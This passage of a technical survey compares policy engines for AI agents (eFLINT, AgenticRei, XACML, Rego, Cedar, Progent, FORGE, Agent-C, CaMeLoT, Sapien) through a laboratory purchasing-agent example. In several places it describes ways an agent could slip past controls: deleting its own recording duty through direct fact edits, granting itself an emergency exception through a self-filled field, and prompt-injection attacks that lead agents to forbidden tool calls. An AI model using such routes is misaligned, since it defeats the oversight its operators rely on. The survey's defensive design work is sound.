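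Van Binsbergen and colleagues list 11 systems that embed the language:

| System | What it tested |
|---|---|
| FLINT Rule Editor | Whether government experts can formalise laws and assess cases with the result |
| Medical Data | Access decisions for the cancer registry |
| Normative Advisors | Agents that consult a separate program about norms |
| Ex-post Enforcement | Agents that decide how to respond to violations, with or without human help |
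| eFLINT-check | Verifying properties of a specification before anyone deploys it |
| Case Management | Informing citizens and civil servants of their duties and options as a case develops |
| Normative Sources | Storing several interpretations of a law, linked to its text |
| AMdEX Fieldlab | Enforcing agreements while organisations exchange data |
| Brane Orchestrator | Planning and distributing data-processing tasks that comply with the rules |
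| JustAct | Reaching consensus between organisations on policies and decisions |
| eFLINT reasoner in DMI | Checking data transactions on a Dutch government-backed platform |

Only the last is an operational service, part of a data exchange released in October 2025. It checks transactions against the exchange's own rules and the GDPR's requirement of a lawful purpose. The others are laboratory prototypes or demonstrations with prospective users. Together they show the language can express many kinds of rules and connect to real software, but they don't measure how often a specification agrees with a lawyer's reading of the text.

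The case-management prototype in *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) handles requests for relief from municipal taxes. Applicants provide their income, age and marital status, and the program works out which duties exist and which actions are available. Its buttons and forms come from the specification, so they change when the rules do. A purchasing agent could receive its current options in the same way instead of inferring them from a written policy.

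In research on multi-agent systems, *A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS* (2022) similarly assigns reasoning about norms to dedicated agents called normative advisors. One advisor can monitor all the agents, or each agent can consult its own while planning. In earlier work with the banks ABN AMRO and ING, van Binsbergen and colleagues created a separate reasoner for each bank-client pair, which informed both sides of their duties. None of the 11 systems, as described, governs an agent built on a language model. An advisor could serve such an agent because it works outside the agent's own reasoning, but the agent can ignore the advice unless another program controls its access to the ordering tool.

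### Two interpreters

The original interpreter, written in Haskell, also serves as a definition of the language. A newer one, eFLINT-clingo, translates specifications into an answer set program and passes them to the solver Clingo. In synthetic tests, the new interpreter was 2 to 25 times as fast as the original on long chains of derivations, and 2 to 17 times as fast at combining and comparing many facts. It was slower in a test that listed prime numbers.

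Van Binsbergen and colleagues also timed eFLINT-clingo and the original on the data exchange's rules, a specification of 1,543 lines. On three scenarios of increasing complexity, eFLINT-clingo took 0.47, 1.15 and 3.71 seconds, and the original took 15.5, 15.4 and 19.5 seconds. The most complex scenario had only 49 statements. eFLINT-clingo can't yet process a scenario one step at a time, so a policy engine built on it would have to re-evaluate the agent's whole history before each tool call. For an agent that runs for weeks, these checks would take longer and longer.

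The new interpreter also corrects an error in how the old one handles negation. *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) gives an example in which an administrator controls every dataset that nobody else controls. After Amy takes control of the X-ray dataset, the old interpreter still reports that the administrator controls it too. Renaming the type "user" to "agent" changes the answer, because the names affect the order in which the interpreter evaluates the rules. A laboratory could get a wrong answer in the same way if one rule derives approval from the absence of objections and other rules derive the objections.

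In tests on 108 pairs of specifications and scenarios, the two interpreters disagreed only in cases that involved this kind of reasoning. When a specification contradicts itself, such as "p holds if p doesn't hold", eFLINT-clingo finds no solution, and when two outcomes are equally consistent, it reports both. In both cases, the old interpreter gives one answer without any warning.

### Time, expertise and control of the input

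The language has no clock, so in the scenario above another program has to add "record-late(2)" at 11:31 on Tuesday. If it doesn't, nobody learns of the violation. Esterhuyse and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they used Clingo to search for scenarios in which people take only permitted actions and still violate a duty. Their specification required users to report each access to data within ten time steps. The search covered scenarios of up to 1,000 states and found no violation, because no action in them advanced the time. After they added a rule that advanced the time with every state, the search found violations. Such a search also finds scenarios in which agents merely neglect their duties, so it doesn't by itself identify conflicts like the one between B and E.

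Lawyers can't easily use eFLINT on their own, so they are meant to work in FLINT, a simpler notation in which they fill in the actor, object and effects of each act from the text of the law. Software experts then complete the eFLINT code and connect it to real systems. Government experts successfully used an editor for this, but van Binsbergen and colleagues report that splitting the work between two languages made it hard for legal and software experts to work together. eFLINT also lacks a tool that explains which rules made a fact true, which a manager would need to contest a reported violation.

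If the purchasing agent could change the facts directly, it could send the statement "-record(Buyer, Lab, 2)" and delete its own duty without filing anything. Van Binsbergen and colleagues recommend restricting what outsiders can submit, but eFLINT doesn't yet have a module system for this, so the surrounding software has to enforce the restriction.

### Languages for contracts and tax law

Symboleo, a language for contracts, is closely related to eFLINT and also builds on Hohfeld's powers and duties, but it has built-in states for a contract, which an eFLINT user would have to define. Its developers and their colleagues have added tools that check Symboleo contracts for errors and translate them into smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Symboleo would suit the laboratory's agreement with Gamma, including delivery and payment, while eFLINT can combine that agreement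 with the GDPR and the laboratory's own rules. Lawyers and programmers use another language, Catala, together to formalise laws that prescribe calculations, such as tax and benefit laws. Its system of exceptions follows the way such laws add special cases to general rules. Catala has no built-in concepts of permission, obligation or power, so the laboratory could use it to calculate the tax on an order but would have to build the duties in rules C and D from scratch.

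## AgenticRei, a deontic policy engine for AI agents

eFLINT cannot rank one norm above another. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present an engine called AgenticRei in which a separate statement can do this. It also attaches duties to permissions, waives duties in stated circumstances and applies bans to whole classes of data. Their June 2026 paper argues that the policy languages companies already use, XACML, Rego and Cedar, mostly cannot express such rules. The documentation of those languages supports only part of that argument.

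### The Rei language

AgenticRei's rules are written in Rei, a language more than twenty years older than the engine. The earliest publication listed in UMBC ebiquity's *Rei* is a report that Lalana Kagal wrote for HP Labs in 2002. In *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, Kagal, Finin and Joshi used Rei to decide which visitors' phones and laptops could use the printers and other devices in an office. Nobody could list the visitors in advance, so the rules referred to properties, such as being an employee, instead of names.

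Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases someone from an obligation. In Kagal and colleagues' example, John no longer has to pay his wife alimony once she remarries. The laboratory could use a dispensation to waive the requirement to file a record for free samples. In standard deontic logic, this waiver would be a permission not to file, which by definition contradicts the obligation to file. In Rei, both rules can stay in the policy, and a meta-policy (a rule about rules) determines which one prevails.

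A meta-policy can name two rules, or two whole policies, and give one priority over the other. It can also set a general precedence. According to Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0*, positive precedence lets permissions and obligations override prohibitions and dispensations, and negative precedence does the reverse. If the laboratory chose positive precedence so that emergency orders could override rule B, its obligations would also override its dispensations, and the waiver for free samples would stop working. A priority between two named rules avoids this.

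Rei also lets agents change one another's rights by sending messages, for example to delegate or revoke a permission. This is a limited form of the institutional power that eFLINT represents. Joshi and colleagues don't list such messages among the features of their prototype.

### Rules B, C and E in Rei

The code below follows AgenticRei's notation but leaves out the definitions of the conditions and of the duty to alert the compliance officer.

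```
lab:Record a deontic:Obligation ;
    deontic:actor            lab:Buyer ;
    deontic:action           lab:FileRecord ;
    deontic:obligedTo        lab:Laboratory ;
    deontic:endingConstraint lab:DayHasPassed .

lab:NormalOrder a deontic:Permission ;
    deontic:actor      lab:Buyer ;
    deontic:action     lab:PlaceOrder ;
    deontic:constraint lab:SupplierApproved ;
    deontic:provision  lab:Record .

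lab:RuleB a deontic:Prohibition ;
    deontic:actor      lab:Buyer ;
    deontic:action     lab:PlaceOrder ;
    deontic:constraint lab:SupplierUnapproved .

lab:EmergencyOrder a deontic:Permission ;
    deontic:actor      lab:Buyer ;
    deontic:action     lab:PlaceOrder ;
    deontic:constraint lab:SupplierUnapproved , lab:ReagentShortage ;
    deontic:provision  lab:Record , lab:Alert .

lab:EmergencyFirst a metapolicy:RulePriority ;
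    metapolicy:greaterPriority lab:EmergencyOrder ;
    metapolicy:lesserPriority  lab:RuleB .
```

Rule C is the obligation "Record". The two permissions include it as a provision, which in Rei means a duty that becomes active once the agent has used the permission. The ending constraint closes the period in which the agent can fulfil the duty. A simple constraint in Rei is one subject-predicate-object statement, so another program has to work out when 24 hours have passed.

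The policy here covers only half of rule E, because it permits the agent to buy the reagent from an unapproved supplier during a shortage but does not oblige it to. Rei could state that obligation, but AgenticRei, like access control, only evaluates attempted actions. The laboratory would need the emergency permission even if it could state the obligation. Kagal and colleagues explain that an agent in Rei must have the right to perform any action it is obliged to perform, so a conflict between an obligation and a prohibition reduces to one between a permission and a prohibition.

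The duty to alert the officer covers the first part of rule D. The ban on false alarms and rule A's daily limit both depend on earlier orders. AgenticRei's knowledge base holds stable rules, not the state of an agent's session, so other software would have to supply the order history with each request.

### One order from call to verdict

At 11:30 on Monday, the agent calls its ordering tool to buy the reagent from Gamma for 600 euros.

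1. **Extract.** After the agent framework has checked the call's format, AgenticRei intercepts it and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource: (Buyer, PlaceOrder, order 2). It adds facts about the order, here that Gamma is unapproved and that the reagent has run out. It also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** The policy engine queries RDFox, a database that can draw logical conclusions from the facts it stores. RuleB and EmergencyOrder both match, and EmergencyFirst selects the permission. The verdict is "permit", with duties to file a record and alert the officer. If only RuleB had matched, the verdict would have been "prohibit". If no rule had matched, or the engine had failed, it would have been "default-deny".
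3. **Apply.** AgenticRei registers the two duties, lets the order go to Gamma and adds the text of the duties to the result that the agent receives.

Agents also send messages to other agents, and these go through the same steps.

The language model takes no part in the decision. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with A2AS, a security framework that places policies in the model's context, where the model may misinterpret them or follow them only partly. With an external engine, a malicious web page can make the agent attempt a forbidden order, but it can't change how the engine applies the policy. The decision still depends on the accuracy of the facts from the extraction step. If the evidence of a shortage were an "urgent" field that the agent filled in itself, the agent could grant itself the emergency exception. The laboratory should take that evidence from its stock system instead.

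AgenticRei logs each decision with the rule that matched, the issuers of any credentials and a fingerprint of the policy version. The managers can later find out which rules applied at 11:30, even if someone has changed them since. The log includes the names of attributes but not their values. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that fully reproducing a decision would also require recording the facts about the request.

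### Registered duties and fulfilled duties

AgenticRei registers a duty before the agent sees the result of its call, so the agent can't prevent the registration, but it can choose whether to fulfill the duty. The original Rei language, from 2003, also left that choice to the agent, and an obligation could list the effects of meeting it and of not meeting it. AgenticRei adds a component that tracks deadlines and triggers an escalation when one passes. If this component were given the 24-hour limit, it could alert the managers on Tuesday that the reagent record was missing.

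AgenticRei would also need confirmation that the agent had filed the glassware record. Joshi and colleagues leave open what should count as evidence that an agent has fulfilled a duty. They plan to use digitally signed receipts, which the record system would issue and AgenticRei would store alongside the duties.

An agent can also have a duty that the engine blocks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may install software but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. The policy denies by default and contains no permission to send the notification. If the notification goes through the same interception and no other policy allows it, AgenticRei will block the action it required. The laboratory would have to add permissions to file records and send alerts. AgenticRei has no equivalent of Irwin and colleagues' accountability check, which was designed to find this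 kind of mistake.

### Duties in XACML, Rego and Cedar

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* says that production engines "mostly cannot" express the constraints in its examples, though the abstract on the university's website says "cannot". The table separates what each language can do from what needs a workaround.

| | Duty attached to a permission | One rule ranked above another | Ban on a class of data |
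|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | Built in, but without tracking | Possible through rule order or a custom algorithm | Needs the classes as attributes |
| Rego | Possible as part of the answer | Possible by writing the exception into the rules | Needs the hierarchy as data |
| Cedar | Only as a note for other software | Impossible if the higher rule is the permission | Built in for declared hierarchies |

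Joshi and colleagues write that they know of no production engine that attaches an obligation to a permission, as their software example does, but XACML has had obligations for years. OASIS, the standards body behind XACML, requires the software that enforces a decision to refuse access unless it understands the attached obligations and can carry them out. In OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, one example lets a physician write to a patient's record provided that the patient receives an email. Joshi and colleagues mention XACML's obligations in their survey of related work, where they make the narrower criticism that XACML doesn't manage them over time.

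That criticism is correct. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), a discussion on the XACML users' mailing list, one participant points out that the component that issues a decision can't detect whether the enforcing software was unable to comply. But XACML gives a stronger guarantee than AgenticRei for duties that software can perform immediately, because the enforcing software sends the email itself instead of relying on the agent to send it.

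Rule C fits XACML less well because the agent has 24 hours to file. The laboratory could define an obligation to "register this duty", which the enforcing software would fulfil by passing the duty to a separate tracker. AgenticRei similarly keeps its deadline tracker separate from its policy engine. XACML can also attach an obligation to a refusal, as Dougherty and colleagues' policies can, but AgenticRei returns duties only with permissions.

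Rego belongs to Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* traces it to Datalog, a logical query language for databases. According to Open Policy Agent's documentation, a decision need not be a yes or a no, and a policy can return any structured data. The laboratory could write:

```
default allow := false
allow if input.supplier.approved
allow if input.reagent_shortage

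duties contains {"do": "file record", "hours": 24} if allow
duties contains {"do": "alert officer", "hours": 1} if {
    allow
    not input.supplier.approved
}
```

This policy allows Monday's order from Gamma and returns both duties with their deadlines. Rego has no built-in construct for duties, so the engine treats the list as ordinary data, and another program has to act on it.

Cedar offers less, since its evaluation produces only "allow" or "deny". A policy can carry annotations, such as a line of advice, which according to Cedar's documentation don't affect evaluation but are available to other software. The laboratory could annotate its permission with "file a record within 24 hours", and a surrounding service could read the note whenever that permission applied, but the text would be the same for every order.

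### Priorities between rules

Ranking is where Cedar is most restricted, because a matching ban always overrides a matching permission. The exception for emergencies has to go inside the ban:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"placeOrder", resource)
unless { resource.approved || context.reagentShortage };
```

This gives the right result if the laboratory controls rule B. If the university's procurement office controls it, the laboratory can't add an exception by writing its own policy. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which documents Cedar's use with Amazon's agent tools, confirms that policies don't refer to or depend on one another. A company can work around this limit outside the Cedar language. For example, NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service built on Cedar with a configurable evaluation priority.

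XACML is more flexible. Besides "deny-overrides" and "permit-overrides", it has a "first-applicable" method, under which the emergency permission would prevail if it came before rule B in the list. Users can also define their own methods and give them parameters, such as a rank for each rule. In Rego, the policy writer puts the exception in the conditions, as in the example above.

In Rei, the priority is a separate, named statement, so an auditor can find EmergencyFirst without working through a list of rules or a custom algorithm. Joshi and colleagues add that a higher authority could control such statements, but they say it is still an open problem to design a protocol that lets a lower authority extend a higher one's rules without overriding them. Without such a protocol, a laboratory that can add priorities to a shared policy could place its own permission above the procurement office's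 ban.

### Classes of data and trusted issuers

In AgenticRei's healthcare example, a single rule forbids agents to read protected health information. When someone declares a new type of record, such as a genetic test result, to be a subclass of health information, the rule covers it without any change. Joshi and colleagues say that someone writing the policy in Cedar or Rego would have to write a condition for each type or maintain a separate list.

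This is an overstatement for Cedar, whose "in" operator matches anything below a given entity in a hierarchy, so a ban on whatever is "in" the health information group also covers a type that someone adds to the group later. In both systems, a person has to put the new type in the right place. But with OWL, which AgenticRei uses, a reasoner could also conclude that anything with a diagnosis code is a health record, even if nobody had classified it. With Cedar or Rego, another program would have to draw that conclusion before requesting a decision.

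Credentials are a similar case, because XACML already lets a policy identify an attribute by its issuer as well as its name. With XACML, the laboratory could require a shortage notice issued by its own stock system. AgenticRei's policies name the authority whose approval counts, although the paper says attribute-based rules can do this only by fixing the issuer's identity outside the policy.

### ODRL

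ODRL, a W3C language for rights over digital content, is closer to Rei, since it has permissions, prohibitions and duties. In the older ODRL 2.0, a duty is a condition for a permission. For example, Alice must pay 5 euros to get permission to play a song. In Rule C, the duty instead comes after the purchase. Version 2.2 also has obligations on the parties, and Fornara and Colombetti (2019) proposed extending it with activation events, which bring a rule into force. An order could then activate the duty to file a record.

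ODRL can handle conflicts, but the setting for this applies to the whole policy, according to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary* (2017). The laboratory could use it to choose how to settle conflicts in general, as with Rei's modality precedence, but not to rank the emergency permission above rule B alone.

Joshi and colleagues also object that ODRL has no enforcement architecture and doesn't manage obligations over time. W3C has started to address part of this in its draft *Formal Semantics*, which describes an evaluator that uses the policies and a description of what has happened to determine which rules are active and which the parties have violated or fulfilled. The section on the evaluator's report is still "pending to be written". Even a finished specification would only define the correct verdicts, so the laboratory would still need software to block orders and track deadlines.

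### The payments policy worked by hand

The paper's most ambitious example combines all these features in a policy for an agent that makes payments. The policy addresses what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep, in which staff gradually relax the limits on a pilot system until it has powers that nobody decided to give it. As they describe it, the agent must not make a high-value payment on its own. Approval from the treasury lifts the ban, and a permitted payment above the legal reporting threshold creates a duty to file a report with the US financial authorities.

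The listed policy contains these rules:

- The agent must not execute a payment if it is high-value.
- The agent may execute a payment if it has treasury approval, and must then file a report.
- The permission has priority over the prohibition.
- Anything without an explicit permission is denied.

Applying them to four payments, assuming that a "large" payment is also above the reporting threshold, gives the following results:

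| Payment | Result that the description implies | Result of the listed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without approval | Permitted | Denied, because no permission matches |
| Small, with approval | Permitted, no report | Permitted, with a duty to report |
| Large, without approval | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Large, with approval | Permitted, with a duty to report | Permitted, with a duty to report |

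The rules give the intended results for large payments but not for small ones. An agent would need the treasury's approval for every payment, however small, and would then have to report each one. This is easy to correct by limiting the existing permission to high-value payments and adding another permission for ordinary ones. If the reporting threshold differs from the limit on unapproved payments, the reporting threshold also needs its own class.

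On authority creep, Joshi and colleagues write that raising the agent's limit becomes a policy change, open to review and audit. But the listed policy contains no amount. It only tests whether a payment belongs to the class "HighValueTransaction", which the extraction step assigns before the policy engine runs. If the limit is a number in the extraction code, a developer could raise it from 10,000 to 50,000 dollars without changing the policy or its fingerprint in the log. For the claim to hold, the amount has to be in the policy or in an ontology stored with it.

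The approval condition is also loose because it tests whether the agent presents a credential from the treasury, but not whether that credential covers this payment. As written, an approval for one large payment would satisfy the condition for another.

A dispensation waives the report if the payee is legally exempt. The rule tests whether a variable stands for an exempt person, but nothing in the listing connects that variable to the payee. The 15-day deadline appears only in a comment, although Rei has an ending constraint for such limits. As in the software example, the agent has a duty to file but no permission to do so.

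Rei has the constructs to correct all of these faults. Still, the faults show how hard it is to get a short deontic policy right, even for the people who designed the language.

### Evidence for AgenticRei

The evidence for AgenticRei consists of five worked policies and a prototype. In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the search for attached duties. The database query took under a millisecond, and communication between the programs took most of the rest. This is fast enough to check every tool call, but the paper doesn't report how large the policy was or how many requests arrived at once.

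The prototype simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer with a list of trusted issuers. It doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so it can't detect a forged credential that names a trusted issuer. Work on connecting the prototype to production agent frameworks is under way.

Joshi and colleagues did not ask anyone outside the team to write policies for the system. They also did not test it with agents performing tasks, so they did not measure how often an agent fulfils a duty it receives as text at the end of a tool result. For rule C, that rate matters more than the speed of the engine, because the laboratory wants a record, not just to be told that one is missing.

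The paper acknowledges that policy authors currently need expertise in both governance and logic. It suggests that a language model could translate written requirements into Rei and that the result could be formally verified. It also notes that Rei has no static check for conflicts. Kagal's specification includes a simpler safeguard called a use case, which states a result that the policy must always give, for example that the dean can print on the colour printer. A use case stating that the agent may make a small payment without approval would have failed on the payments policy and exposed the missing permission.

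## History-based policy engines for AI agents

AgenticRei needs other software to supply the agent's order history with each request. Since 2025, researchers in security and program verification have built policy engines that record the history themselves and use it to decide whether to allow the next tool call. A policy in these engines describes which sequences of calls are acceptable, and most of the policy languages have no terms for duties or rights.

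Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, show why sequences of calls matter, using the example of an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, mentions ammunition in the free text of the manifest and dispatches the aircraft. Each call is allowed on its own, but together they misuse the medical emblem. Similarly, two 3,000-euro orders on one day break rule A, although each is allowed on its own.

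### Progent, AgentSpec and PCAS

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an engine whose rules allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent works. A solver compares each update with the policy in force. Updates that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but someone has to approve any that add permissions. Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as email and banking, in which attackers plant instructions in the text the agent reads.

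Progent can handle rule A only indirectly. After the glassware order, an update could lower the price limit from 5,000 to 700 euros. This narrows the policy, so it needs no approval, but the language model has to propose the right limit after every order. Restoring the limit on Tuesday morning widens the policy, so someone has to approve it. Progent can't handle rule C because its rules can't refer to past or future calls.

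In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response. For example, if the agent starts a payment above some threshold, the user must confirm it. Kekatos and colleagues count both AgentSpec and Progent among the systems that miss a violation spread over several calls.

According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), an engine called PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, called FORGE. FORGE stores every message, tool call and result in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before each action, it evaluates allow and deny rules written in Datalog, and a denial always overrides an allow. One policy blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends, directly or indirectly, on both an untrusted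 document and a sensitive file. FORGE guarantees that its policies are enforced if every relevant action passes through its monitor and the recorded facts are accurate.

The laboratory could write rule C for FORGE as a condition on finishing:

```
Deny(a) :- EndsRun(a), Ordered(x), not Filed(x).
```

FORGE would then block the agent from ending its run while any order lacks a record. This works only if ending the run is an action that FORGE can intercept, such as sending a final message. For rule A, the policy could call an outside function that looks up the day's spending.

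### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of calls. Its main predicates are Before, After and Seq, and each can compare the arguments of two calls. For example, a customer-service agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer. Rules can also refer to a tool's current state through functions that the tool's developers provide.

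Agent-C translates the rules into a first-order formula Ψ and the calls so far into a formula τ. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to τ and asks the solver Z3 whether

τ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, which means that at least one continuation would comply. If Z3 doesn't confirm this, the model has to try again. With a model whose weights are public, Agent-C intervenes during generation and discards only the faulty part of the call. With a commercial model, it has to ask for a whole new call.

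Rule C becomes

After(order(id = x), True, file(id = y), x == y).

Agent-C permits every order under this rule, because the agent could still file the record later. When the model stops calling tools and writes its final answer, Agent-C checks whether every order has a record. If so, the run ends as "safe"; otherwise, it ends as an "error". Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C accepts keeps the trace compliant and that every run ending as "safe" satisfies all the rules. However, Agent-C doesn't make the agent file anything. An After rule also can't refer to the results of later calls, so a failed attempt to file would still satisfy rule C.

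Agent-C has no operator for sums. For rule A, the developer of the ordering tool would have to supply a function that returns the day's spending. The precondition for an order at price p would then be

state(spent_today()) + p <= 5000.

The guarantee assumes that no other process changes the tool's state during the run. A second agent with its own access to the budget would break that assumption. Zhou and Zhang mention a similar limit in Bounded Agents, an engine that tracks session history and budgets. Its guarantee assumes that the engine admits requests one at a time.

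Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company rules. In the table, "Completed" means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

| Agent | Retail: followed the rules | Retail: completed | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
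| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The perfect scores mainly confirm that the enforcement works, since Kamath and colleagues had encoded the benchmark's own rules. The gain in completed tasks is harder to interpret, because an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task in which it broke a rule. In another 17 retail conversations, the simulated customer pressed for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these conversations without Agent-C and in none with it.

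Smaller models gained more. Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of the retail tasks with Agent-C, compared with 37.4% with AgentSpec and 25.5% without any safeguard. AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### CaMeLoT

A check at the end of the run comes too late if the supplier has already shipped the goods. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which one language model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model, without access to tools, reads untrusted text and returns values for the program to use. Since the program contains every tool call the agent may make, including those in branches and loops, another program can analyse it in advance. *Language-Based Agent Control*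 (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also checks agent-written programs before running them, but uses a type checker.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each state has labels for the tool being called, the tools already called and whether the arguments come from a trusted source. A model checker tests every path against formulas in computation tree logic, a temporal logic for systems with several possible futures. AG φ means that φ holds in every state on every path, and AF φ means that every path eventually reaches a state where φ holds. If a formula fails, the planner receives the path that violates it and tries to repair the plan.

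Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and must resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. Rule C follows the same pattern:

AG(call_order → AF call_file).

This formula would reject a plan that orders something and never files a record, so it catches the omission before the agent buys anything. But it would accept a plan with Monday's sequence of calls: order the glassware, order the reagent, file the glassware record. Each order has a filing call somewhere after it, and the model doesn't contain order numbers, so the missing reagent record goes unnoticed. A stricter formula uses AX, which refers to the next state on every path, and U, for "until":

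AG(call_order → AX A[¬call_order U call_file]).

The formula requires a filing call between any two orders and another after the last one. Monday's plan fails, but the planner can repair it by filing each record right after its order. The formula doesn't check that each record describes the right order.

Rule A cannot be translated because the model leaves out prices. CaMeL's own runtime checks could test the price of each order, but they would need an outside counter to track the total.

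The guarantee covers only the plan. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so it can't verify that a filing call will succeed. It also ignores branch and loop conditions, treating either outcome as possible. A loop that files a record for each of the day's orders might fail the check because the model allows the loop to end too early.

The strongest results come from the security-alert scenario. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose seven rules that CaMeL can't express and wrote one unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. CaMeLoT also rejected all four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote when the user's request invited shortcuts such as skipping an approval. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on tool calls.

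### Sapien

An agent often can't write a complete plan in advance, because it learns what to do from what it reads. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose each step within limits that depend on its earlier steps. Before each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model receives no outside text at this stage, so an attacker can't influence what it writes.

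A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls. A dot means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars let separate sequences interleave. The policy can store the results of earlier calls and use Python functions to compare new arguments with them. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it can require the agent to read the invoices first and then pay Acme the amount it found. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap, which the language model fills once the agent has fetched the list. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully, the policy can use another language model's answer to a yes-or-no question.

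Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton and blocks any call that doesn't fit a permitted sequence. The guarantee holds only if the policy reflects what the user wanted, the tools behave as documented, and the agent can't bypass the check.

Rule A could look roughly like this, assuming that the list of orders starts out empty:

```
(order(price=PREDICATE(in_budget))@orders)*

def in_budget(p):
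    return p + sum(o.args["price"] for o in orders) <= 5000
```

The function adds the new price to the prices of all earlier orders. But each policy covers only one task. If the laboratory's staff give the agent two tasks on Monday, each task starts with an empty list of orders, so the agent can spend 10,000 euros in total.

The closest version of rule C is

(order . file)*

which blocks a second order until the agent has filed the first record. The agent may still stop after an order, because Sapien accepts any beginning of a permitted sequence. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien provides safety but not liveness, so it does nothing if a planted instruction persuades the agent to stop working.

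Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, rather than counting how often attacks fooled the agent. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications, they chose attacks that misuse tools the task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 such attacks, compared with 32% for the list. Most of the remaining attacks relied on the content of a file or message, which is hard to check with code.

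With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without any policy, depending on the model. Checking a call usually took under a millisecond, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without.

### Rules A and C compared

| Engine | Rule A as a running total | Rule C as a condition on finishing |
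|---|---|---|
| Progent | Only if an update lowers the price limit after each order | No |
| FORGE | With an outside function that looks up the total | If ending the run is an action it can block |
| Agent-C | With a function supplied by the tool's developer | Yes, but it marks a bad ending instead of preventing it |
| CaMeLoT | No | Yes, but without matching records to orders |
| Sapien | Within one task | Only if ending the task requires a tool call |

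A condition on finishing also changes rule C by replacing the 24-hour limit with the end of the run. If the run ends on Monday evening, Agent-C marks it as an error because both records are missing, although the agent has until Tuesday to file them. If the run ends on Friday, the reagent record is already three days late.

The monitor by Kekatos and colleagues supports rules with time limits. It uses MonPoly to check the temporal part of its rules and considers only past events. It could refuse every new order while an earlier one has been unrecorded for more than 24 hours, but it couldn't act if the agent placed no more orders. Kekatos and colleagues also warn that one tool call can make several facts true at once. A program that logs them as successive events distorts the time limits without anyone noticing.

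### Policies written by a language model

Few people can write these formulas, so most of the projects also tested whether a language model could. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail rules for Agent-C. An agent built on Qwen3-8B then followed the rules in every task and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with the handwritten version. The generated rules contained some superfluous checks. The test measures only the agent's results, so it would not reveal a translation error that none of the 115 tasks triggered.

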